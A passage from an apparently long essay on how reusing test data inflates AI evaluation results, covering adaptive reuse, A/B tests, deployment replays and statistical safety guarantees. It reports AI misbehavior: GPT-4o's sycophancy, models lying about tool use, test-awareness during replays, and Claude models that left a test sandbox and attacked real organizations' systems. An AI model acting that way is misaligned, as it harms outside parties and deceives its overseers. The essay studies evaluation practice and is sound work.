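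With eight candidates per round and three promotions, there are about 80 million possible histories by round 100. If the two systems differ on 10% of 10,000 items, allowing for all these histories raises the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect from roughly 1.2 points in the first round to only about 2.7 points in round 100.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a modest task, predicting forest type from map data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method 30 times with a reused test of 2,000 items and 30 times with 10,000. They then used 50,000 separate items to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. These are the results for REUSE and four of its seven rivals, with gains in percentage points of accuracy:

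| Rule for promoting a change | False / all promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain | False / all promotions, 10,000 items | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the round | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Same rule, but building on any of the four best versions | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
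| 5% divided among all 1,600 comparisons | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

The other three rivals, which also promoted the highest score, made 34 to 72 false promotions with the smaller test and 18 to 62 with the larger one.

REUSE made no false promotions, but picking the highest-scoring version each time led to equally good final systems. The bad steps this allowed were small (the worst was a loss of 0.89 points), and later changes made up for them. A developer who cares only about the final system might reasonably skip REUSE. It matters more if each version goes into use immediately, as it might in a hospital, because patients treated with a worse version don't benefit from a later correction.

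The comparison also tests REUSE's screening, not just its acceptance rule. REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development items and sent only the promising ones to the reused test. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used that test only about four times per run, while the rival methods used it in every round. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening and ran REUSE with and without its final test. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that weren't real improvements when it had the test, but made six false promotions in ten runs without it. The test therefore helps prevent false promotions, but some of REUSE's success in the main experiment probably came from rarely needing it.

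The experiment also doesn't show that adaptive reuse caused the false promotions. The rule that divided 5% among 1,600 comparisons gave the agent full scores and made no allowance for adaptivity, yet it made no false promotions either. Most of the errors in the table probably came from accepting tiny, lucky gains. REUSE's main advantage over that rule is its proof, which covers even an agent that deliberately exploits the feedback. REUSE also made much better progress on the smaller test.

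The proof holds only if the agent receives no information from the test except the promotion decisions. If an engineer reads the failed items and suggests a fix, the proof no longer applies. It also covers only items like those in the test.

### The pace of automated development

Research agents are commonly set up to make one change at a time and keep it if the main score on their validation data improves. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) includes such an agent in its comparison. This setup is the "highest score" rule from the table with one candidate per round, and agents can apply it very quickly. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), an agent ran 101 experiments in one night, using about eight hours of graphics processor time. A research field that publishes fifty results a year on a benchmark would take about two years to produce that many. Twenty such agents could run more experiments in one night than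 the 1,830 submissions that 200 teams made to the photo-rating contest Blum and Hardt studied.

Testing many more systems would add little error if they were all fixed in advance. On a test of 10,000 items, going from 100 systems to 100,000 raises the possible error from 2.0 percentage points to 2.8. In the worst adaptive case, the error grows with the square root of the number of queries, so the same increase could multiply it by about 32, up to the maximum possible error. A benchmark that stayed reliable through years of use by people may therefore become unreliable within a month of use by agents.

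Not all development can speed up this much. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) reports an average of only two to four experiments per project per day when every experiment required training a deep learning model. A developer can try changes to a prompt or a safety filter much faster, and can make many of them after training ends.

Automation also makes the problem easier to control, because a program can log every query an agent makes and limit what the agent gets back, whereas nobody can say how often a team of engineers has looked at a dashboard. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of their agents' workspace and let the agents access them only through a program that returned a score or a single bit. Developers can also hide some tests from automated researchers altogether. If they let an agent use a safety test, they should report both the number of queries and what each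 one returned, because a thousand yes-or-no answers reveal much less than a thousand full sets of scores.

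## Feedback from live use

Developers can limit how often they query a benchmark, but a product in use produces feedback continuously. Users rate answers, complain, report accidents and leave records of what they asked. All of this comes from the target environment, and developers use it to build the next version.

Developers collect some feedback from live use through deliberate trials. In an *A/B test*, they give some users a new version and the rest the old one, then compare the two groups. In a *staged release*, they give the new version to a small group first and extend it to more people if nothing goes wrong. Both are forms of online evaluation. Developers also learn from incident reports and turn real conversations into tests for later models.

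| Source of feedback | Who bears the risk | Exposure claim | Performance claim | Procedure claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who get the new version, often without knowing it | False for that version | Holds only for what the test measured | Fails for anyone without users to test on |
| Staged release | The first group, who may be staff or volunteers | False for that version | Holds for people and uses like those in the first group | Fails for anyone who can't run a supervised trial |
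| Incident reports | Users of the earlier version, and sometimes bystanders | Can hold for the new version, but not for the product's whole history | Weak if it rests on tests built from the same incidents | Fails without an earlier deployment |
| Tests from real conversations | Users of the earlier version | Can hold for the new version, but not for the product's whole history | Depends on how the developers chose the conversations | Fails without a large store of conversations |

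A staged release limits harm because a fault reaches fewer people before someone notices it. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before its launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI began GPT-6 Astra's release with a restricted period inside the company, and what it learned there shaped the monitoring it added to the public version.

Even if the first stage turns up no serious failures, a full release could still produce many. Suppose 200 partners have 500 conversations each and none goes badly wrong. The developers can be 95% confident that the true rate of such failures is below about 3 in 100,000. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 15,000 bad conversations a week. The calculation also holds only if somebody recognizes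 the failures, which users may not do if they enjoy them.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release the next day and spent the weekend watching how people used the model. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

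OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. The offline tests, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in the A/B test seemed to like it.

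Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release warned that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over this vague unease, and later called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered it the biggest mistake of the episode.

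A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI surer that users liked the update, without showing whether it was good for them. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also use as one of their measures. So OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then tested whether it did. OpenAI believes that the new reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

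The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. Separate tests of each change therefore don't support a claim about how the full update performs.

Users in the A/B test bore the risk first, followed by everyone who used the updated model. They had little chance to judge it because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, didn't announce it in advance, and gave too little information in its release notes.

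OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. This moves the risk to people who have accepted it, though volunteers may not resemble the lonely or distressed users whom a sycophantic model could harm most.

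### Tests built from past failures

Developers can also learn from real conversations without giving anyone the new model. For example, they can collect conversations that earlier models handled badly and test whether the new model does better. OpenAI built the main content-safety test in the GPT-5.5 card around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers, and it warns that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary use.

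Comparisons between models can mislead too. Suppose an old and a new model each consistently mishandle one conversation in ten, and their failures are unrelated. If developers build a test entirely from the old model's failures, the old model will fail every item and the new one will fail about a tenth of them. The new model will look far better, even though users would get just as many bad answers as before. Such a test can check whether developers have fixed old faults, but it leaves out the conversations that only the new model gets wrong.

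### Replaying ordinary conversations

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method that avoids this bias by choosing conversations at random:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. Pick a random message from a user in each and delete everything after it.
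2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a set of grading instructions, have another AI model apply them, and use the share of bad replies as a forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three forecast releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

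| Misbehavior | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because the replay predicted almost exactly the threefold increase that occurred. The worst miss was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming no change would have been much closer. The miss on emotional dependence is also worrying, because that category is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

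Assuming no change did surprisingly well against the replay. The replay beat it in 11 of the 20 categories and had no advantage on the average score that Williams and colleagues chose in advance. They point out that the replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Developers care most about large changes, but before release they don't know which categories will have them, so they can't rely on the replay only in those categories.

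The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content across the three releases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older tests, which were built from difficult conversations.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed one suspected cause.

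Replays also miss some faults altogether. OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It covers only a single reply, so it can't capture how a model and a user influence each other over a long conversation, although early experiments with more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Old conversations can't show how people will use a new tool. Graders rely on the model's written reasoning to identify some kinds of deception, so they may miss deception when the model leaves its intentions out of that reasoning.

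Chat replays don't look like tests, which is one of the method's main advantages. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations, it labeled 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

Replays are harder for *agents*, which can edit files and use other software. An untested agent working on live systems during a replay could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another AI model imitate those systems' responses. In a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, OpenAI found 34 serious problems with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with its predecessor. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work by several models. Astra still did better than its predecessor when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed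 this awareness.

### Whether a replay is offline

The GPT-5.5 card states that its results come from "an offline setting" except where noted, and those results include replays. Calling replays offline is fair in a narrow sense, because no user receives the new model's replies during the replay.

Calling the whole development process offline would be misleading, though. Each model's live use provides the test data for the next one, and OpenAI says replays have already influenced its safety measures and release decisions. It also compares forecasts with live results to improve the replay software. In one test of GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, some of the replayed work came from employees' use of an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI disclosed this, so it isn't peeking, but the model had already been in live use. "Tested on conversations from live use of earlier versions" would be a more accurate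 label than "offline".

The procedure claim is weaker still, because a new company has no conversations to replay. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. It worked fairly well for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehavior than for the rest. A small developer could therefore use WildChat to check a chatbot, but would learn much less about an agent.

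### Sandboxes connected to the internet

The exposure claim can also fail by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own security test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

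In these tests, models had to find a piece of hidden data in a fictional network. According to the instructions, they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The models then attacked real systems. In the most worrying case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

The exposure claim failed even though no one used the results to choose a model, so this wasn't peeking. The risk also fell on three organizations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

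A developer who claims that a system ran only in a sandbox needs evidence about both the system and the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and had monitored evaluations less thoroughly than other work, especially those in outside companies' environments. Anthropic now asks its partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and watch each run so they can stop it. Anthropic could correct its record only because it had kept the transcripts. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

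Anthropic at first considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models repeatedly wrote that their environment was simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers replayed one incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased toward continuing the task. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

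Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Using the incidents this way is sensible, but it turns them into development data. As with SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra, passing these tests later would mainly show that the developer had fixed a known fault.

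### Why developers should still learn from live use

Suppose the imaginary hospital reports that its dosing policy gives too much sedative to patients with kidney failure. It would be indefensible for the developers to ignore a reported fault they could fix just so that they could still truthfully call the policy "offline" and say they used only old records.

Live use also reveals things that no earlier test could, such as new uses that don't appear in older records. OpenAI says it learned from the GPT-4o episode how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. Since every release exposes someone to risk, a trial with a small group is usually safer than giving a new version to everyone at once.

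This is a convincing case for using feedback, but it doesn't justify every trial that produces feedback. Live use is hardest to replace when nobody has thought of the problem. People at OpenAI, however, had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. They could have written a test for it and run it without involving users.

The argument also gives developers no reason to hide what they did. The hospital's supplier could write: "We trained version 3 on hospital records, including 6,000 stays in which doctors used version 2. We changed its sedative limits after eleven incident reports, two of them serious. We then tried it on sixty consenting patients and made no further changes." The hospital could then see that the last trial hadn't influenced the design.

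A language-model developer should also report how many people took part in A/B tests, whether they knew it, and what the tests measured. It should identify tests built from past failures and disclose accidents in test environments. If it publishes forecasts, it should date them and later publish the observed rates.

The date of a forecast matters because forecasts can be revised. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts after the release, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse. Their paper reports the overall comparisons for all three stages. OpenAI's shorter public summary describes the forecasts only as "pre-registered", so a reader could easily think they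 all came before the release.

The conversations are private, so outsiders usually can't check the observed rates unless a developer gives an independent group access. Anthropic has agreed to do this for its security incidents, letting METR examine transcripts and question staff for an initial eight weeks.

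## How much peeking inflates results

One objection is that peeking rarely matters. Researchers have tuned image and language models on test data for years, yet the models have kept improving, and those who have measured the effect mostly find it small. If the same is true of safety tests, developers who peek are breaking a rule but doing little damage.

### Tuning 36,000 models

The most direct measurement comes from Fregonara and colleagues, who used five benchmarks. One is a simplified digit-recognition task (MNIST-1D) and another consists of small photographs (CIFAR-10). In the other three, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). On each benchmark they took eight neural networks and repeated these steps 30 times per network:

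1. Split the data at random into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set about as large as the validation set.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the highest validation score and the model with the highest test score.
4. Compare the two models' test scores.

The validation and test sets are interchangeable, so models chosen on either should be equally good on average, and any difference in step 4 is inflation. A check on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 supports this, with the models chosen on test data scoring 86.12% and those chosen on validation data scoring 86.16%.

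| Benchmark | Test items | Average inflation per network, in points | Runs with no inflation | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% | None |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% | Two neighbors swap |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | Two neighbors swap |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | None |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% | None |

Tuning on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage after about three hyperparameter combinations on four of the benchmarks, and after about 13 on CIFAR-10. This was almost bound to happen, because the model with the highest test score can't score lower than one chosen without the test set. However, in 20 of the 24 pairings of network and benchmark in the main results, and 15 of the 16 in an appendix, the average inflation was smaller than the run-to-run variation in scores tuned without the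 test set. Tuning on the test set didn't change which network scored best on any benchmark.

The comparison with ordinary variation makes inflation look less harmful than it is. Random variation raises some scores and lowers others, so averaging more runs reduces it. Averaging doesn't remove inflation, because inflation never lowers a score.

The rankings did not change because every network got the same treatment. If researchers had tuned only the second-placed network on test data, it would have taken first place on three of the five benchmarks. On MRPC, for example, RoBERTa tuned on test data scores 87.1%, above the 86.2% DeBERTa scores without such tuning. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison favors the network tuned on test data. Such unequal comparisons are a realistic worry in offline reinforcement learning, given how much online tuning varies between studies.

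Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, and that they measured one search of 30 combinations, not years of tuning by many teams.

### Benchmarks after years of reuse

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a whole field reuses a test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

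The pattern of accuracy losses on the new images doesn't fit a decade of peeking. If models had adapted to the old test images, the newest models should have adapted most and lost the most accuracy on the new ones, but they lost less than older models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they noted that their results couldn't rule out that every model's old score was inflated by roughly the same amount.

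The new ImageNet test had a selection bias of its own. To choose new images about as clear as the old ones, Recht and colleagues asked paid workers whether each image matched its label and measured the share who said yes. With only about ten workers per image, this measurement was noisy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare choosing images this way to flipping every coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins look rigged, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

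Some of the new images had likewise scored high agreement by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this luck left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Peeking could account for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets.

Machine learning contests on the website Kaggle avoid this difficulty. Kaggle usually splits one test set at random into a public part and a private part. Teams see their public scores during the contest, but the private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions. It found little sign of overfitting, which typically inflated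 accuracy by less than a percentage point even among the top submissions.

Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy were exceptions, with larger gaps between public and private scores. In one, the split between public and private test items wasn't properly random. Three had a public or private set of only 90 to 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 items that came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as overfitting, since small tests give noisy scores anyway, but they suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against it.

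Peeking can also distort rankings. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, and *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to overfitting.

### The best of twenty scores

Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose developers test 20 equally good candidates, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, meaning that random error typically moves it by about that much. A test of about 280 questions gives this standard error for a system that gets half of them right. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high:

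1.87 × 3 ≈ 5.6 points

The 1.87 comes from the formula behind Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's budget curves, with F as the standard normal distribution and b = 20. Other numbers of candidates give other multipliers:

| Candidates tried | Multiplier | Inflation with 280 questions | Inflation with 28,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
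| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 | 0.97 |

Test size again matters more than the number of candidates, since 100 times as many questions cut the inflation to a tenth. Adaptive reuse of the test, as in the coin-flip attack on leaderboards, can inflate scores much more.

Fregonara and colleagues measured less inflation than this arithmetic predicts. For 30 equally good models that get about 68% of RTE's 509 questions right, it predicts 4.2 points, but the largest average they measured was 2.8. For CIFAR-10, it predicts nearly half a point, but the largest average was 0.18.

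One reason is that the candidates weren't equally good. If one combination of settings is clearly better than the rest, it will probably score highest on both the validation and test sets, so luck has little effect on which one is picked. When there was no inflation, both methods had nearly always picked the same model.

Another reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If a test happens to contain unusually easy images, similar models all benefit, so none gains an advantage over the others.

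For candidates with the same accuracy p that agree on a share a of the questions, the inflation shrinks by a factor of

√( (1 − a) / (2p(1 − p)) )

At those ImageNet models' average accuracy of 75.6% and agreement of 85%, the factor is 0.64, which would reduce the 5.6 points in the example to 3.6. Mania and colleagues use the similarity between models to prove a tighter limit on the error, which allows about four times as many models to be evaluated on the ImageNet test as the standard calculation does.

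This protection requires testing every candidate on the same items. In a hospital trial, each policy would be tested on different patients, so one policy could get the healthier ones. A simulator that generates new episodes for every policy has the same problem, though developers can often avoid it by reusing starting conditions.

So far only the score has been wrong, and the chosen system has been as good as the alternatives. Tuning for too long can also lead to a worse choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed a large collection of tuning runs. They measured how much of the progress in each run was later lost:

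(final error − lowest error of any earlier choice) / (starting error − lowest error of any earlier choice)

All these error rates are measured on test data the search never used. Suppose a search starts with a setting that has a 20% error rate, moves to one with 15%, and ends with one at 21% because it looked slightly better on the validation data. The search first cut the error by 5 points and then raised it by 6, so the ratio is 6/5, or 1.2. Anything above 1 means the developers would have done better to keep the setting they started with.

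Among runs that improved noticeably on their starting point, about 60% lost nothing, but about 10% scored above 1. The developers in these runs didn't peek at the final test, so honest tuning on noisy scores can also go wrong. Schneider and colleagues are most concerned about small datasets. They also describe a comparison by Schröder and colleagues in which a search that learned from earlier scores overfitted more than random search but found slightly better models. Results from random search may therefore understate the risk of tuning with the more efficient methods that developers often use.

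### From rankings to safety limits

The reassuring evidence mostly concerns average accuracy on fairly large tests, with test data much like the training data. It is strongest for identifying the best model. A safety claim, however, is usually that a system stays within some limit, rarely does something terrible, or will behave well in a new setting.

A small error can make a system appear to meet a fixed limit, such as the cost limits in DSRL, even if the ranking stays the same. On RTE, a small language model called DistilBERT came last of the eight networks however Fregonara and colleagues tuned it. It scored 59.1% on average when tuned without the test set and 61.9% when tuned on it. If a customer required 60%, tuning on the test set would lead them to accept a model that should have failed.

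A small inflation in accuracy is much more serious when failures are rare. Suppose 20 versions of a chatbot each give dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Developers test each version on 10,000 conversations, the size that Roelofs and colleagues suggest, and expect about ten failures per version. If the results are independent, the version with the fewest failures will have between four and five on average. Its accuracy will appear to be about 99.95% instead of 99.9%. That inflation of 0.05 percentage points is smaller than any in Fregonara and colleagues' results, but the version's reported rate of dangerous advice is less than half the true rate.

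When failures are rare, the relative precision of a measured failure rate depends on the expected number of failures. If a system has a small probability p of failing each of n tests, the standard error of its measured failure rate is roughly 1/√(n·p) of the rate itself. That is 10% with 100 expected failures and 32% with ten. Measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate with the same relative precision as a one-in-a-thousand rate takes 1,000 times as many tests.

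Safety tests are often much smaller than 10,000 items, because realistic scenarios take effort to build and trials on patients carry risks. In DSRL, researchers run each trained policy for 20 episodes. Even a large test can mislead if its items resemble each other, as in the Kaggle contest with 4,000 items from seven people. A thousand variations on ten blackmail scenarios may give little more information than the original ten.

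Small tests also make rankings less reliable. *MS MARCO* (2021), which examines a search engine benchmark, took the system that ranked first on a public leaderboard with 5,793 queries and scored it on 45 private ones. It ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the scoring method. Overfitting may not be the reason, because 45 queries are too few to separate good systems reliably. A developer who picked the winner on those 45 would therefore be relying heavily on luck.

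### Choosing a system for changed conditions

Safety claims also often concern conditions that differ from those in training. A sandbox differs from the live product, and a second hospital has different patients and equipment. The best direct evidence on peeking under such conditions comes from *domain generalization*, a field in which researchers train a system on data from several settings, or domains, and test it on data from a new one.

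Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. They held back each domain in turn and trained 20 models per method on the others, each with different hyperparameters. They then chose among the 20 in several ways, including using validation images from the training domains, which a real developer would have, and using images from the held-back domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

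These are some of the accuracies in the new domains. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the training domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to make the model rely on clues that work equally well in all of them.

| Method and data | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average of seven collections | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| IRM, average of seven collections | 66.0 | 69.2 |
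| Ordinary training, wildlife photographs | 47.2 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8 | 70.2 |

Choosing on the new domain moved IRM from eighth of the nine methods to second. Most of its improvement came from Colored MNIST, an artificial task in which a digit's color is a helpful clue in some domains and misleading in another. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would trail ordinary training whichever way the researchers chose. On the more realistic wildlife photographs, all nine methods gained between 3.0 and 6.3 points. On most of the other collections, choosing on the new domain made little difference.

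These gains mostly reflect better performance on the new domain rather than luck, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models on a fifth of its images and scored them on the rest. The performance claim can hold for that domain, but the procedure claim fails for a developer who has no data from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, and that researchers who choose on the test domain should disclose it and limit their access. They allowed themselves 20 looks per method and always used the last checkpoint, so more looks could produce larger gains.

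Training data can be a poor guide to performance in new conditions because shortcuts that help in familiar ones may fail. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly in the new domain. For example, a model that relied on color would do well on validation images with the same color pattern as the training images and badly once the pattern reversed. A developer could learn from the new domain's data which shortcut to avoid, which is far more useful than learning which of 20 similar models got a lucky score.

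Peeking can completely defeat the purpose of a test. VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about pictures, designed so that common answers in training are uncommon in the test. For example, if "yes" is usually right in training, "no" is usually right in the test. A good score is supposed to show that a model uses the picture instead of guessing from the question. But the benchmark has no official validation set, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that almost all published methods used the test set to choose models. Developers could therefore choose settings that exploit the reversal without intending to.

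To show how little a high score might mean, the paper tested deliberately crude programs. One ignored the picture and gave random answers, favoring those that had been rare in training. Such programs, including one that answered at random, beat the best published methods on some types of question. The paper warns that overfitting is a greater risk here than on ordinary benchmarks, because the best settings for the test are likely to differ greatly from those for the training data.

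Testing on several new domains makes it harder to tailor a system to any one. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap between the two ways of choosing as a measure of possible leakage, and finds that this gap shrinks with more test domains. Developers can also reserve one setting for tuning and another for the final test, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does. For example, the developer of an X-ray program could tune it on one hospital's images and test it on another's. This is harder for a dosing policy, because nobody can score it directly from a second hospital's records.

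## What peeking does to a statistical guarantee

Some developers go further than reporting a score and promise, with 95% confidence, that their policy stays within a safety limit. Such a guarantee has this form:

Pr(the released policy's true failure rate ≤ the limit) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the chance of error that the developers accept, often 5%. The same form works for an average cost. The probability describes the procedure that led to the release, since the policy itself either meets the limit or doesn't. If δ is 5% and the developers repeated the whole procedure many times with new test data, including any steps they left out of their report, at most 5% of the repetitions would end with the release of a policy that breaks the limit.

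The calculation is valid only if the developers fixed the policy before anyone saw the test data, because otherwise the policy may suit those particular episodes. They must also know how many policies they tested and allow for that number. Peeking violates one or both of these conditions.

The test must also resemble deployment. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes over time, and note that advertisers often retrain their systems daily for this reason. A simulator that differs from the ward weakens the guarantee in the same way even if nobody peeks, and correcting for the number of tests won't fix it.

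### Fifty clean episodes

Suppose the developers of the imaginary hospital's dosing policy run it on 50 simulated stays, and none ends in a dangerous overdose. If the stays are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of 50 clean stays is (1 − p)^50. The developers want to know which failure rates would make this result unlikely, so they set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

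They can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5.8%. A policy that fails 6% of the time exceeds this limit but has a 4.5% chance (0.94^50) of passing by luck, which is within the 5% error they accepted.

Now suppose they have 20 policies that all fail 6% of the time. They give each one its own 50 stays, release one that passes, and report only its test. The chance that at least one passes is

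1 − (1 − 0.045)^20 ≈ 0.60

The reported test is genuine, with 50 stays and no overdoses. But about 60% of the time, the procedure produces a false certificate.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 20 policies, so that each test may wrongly pass a policy only 0.25% of the time. Each policy then needs about 100 clean stays, because (1 − 0.058)^100 ≈ 0.0025. The chance of a false certificate falls to about 4%, but the developers have to simulate up to 2,000 stays.

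The same calculation for other numbers of policies gives:

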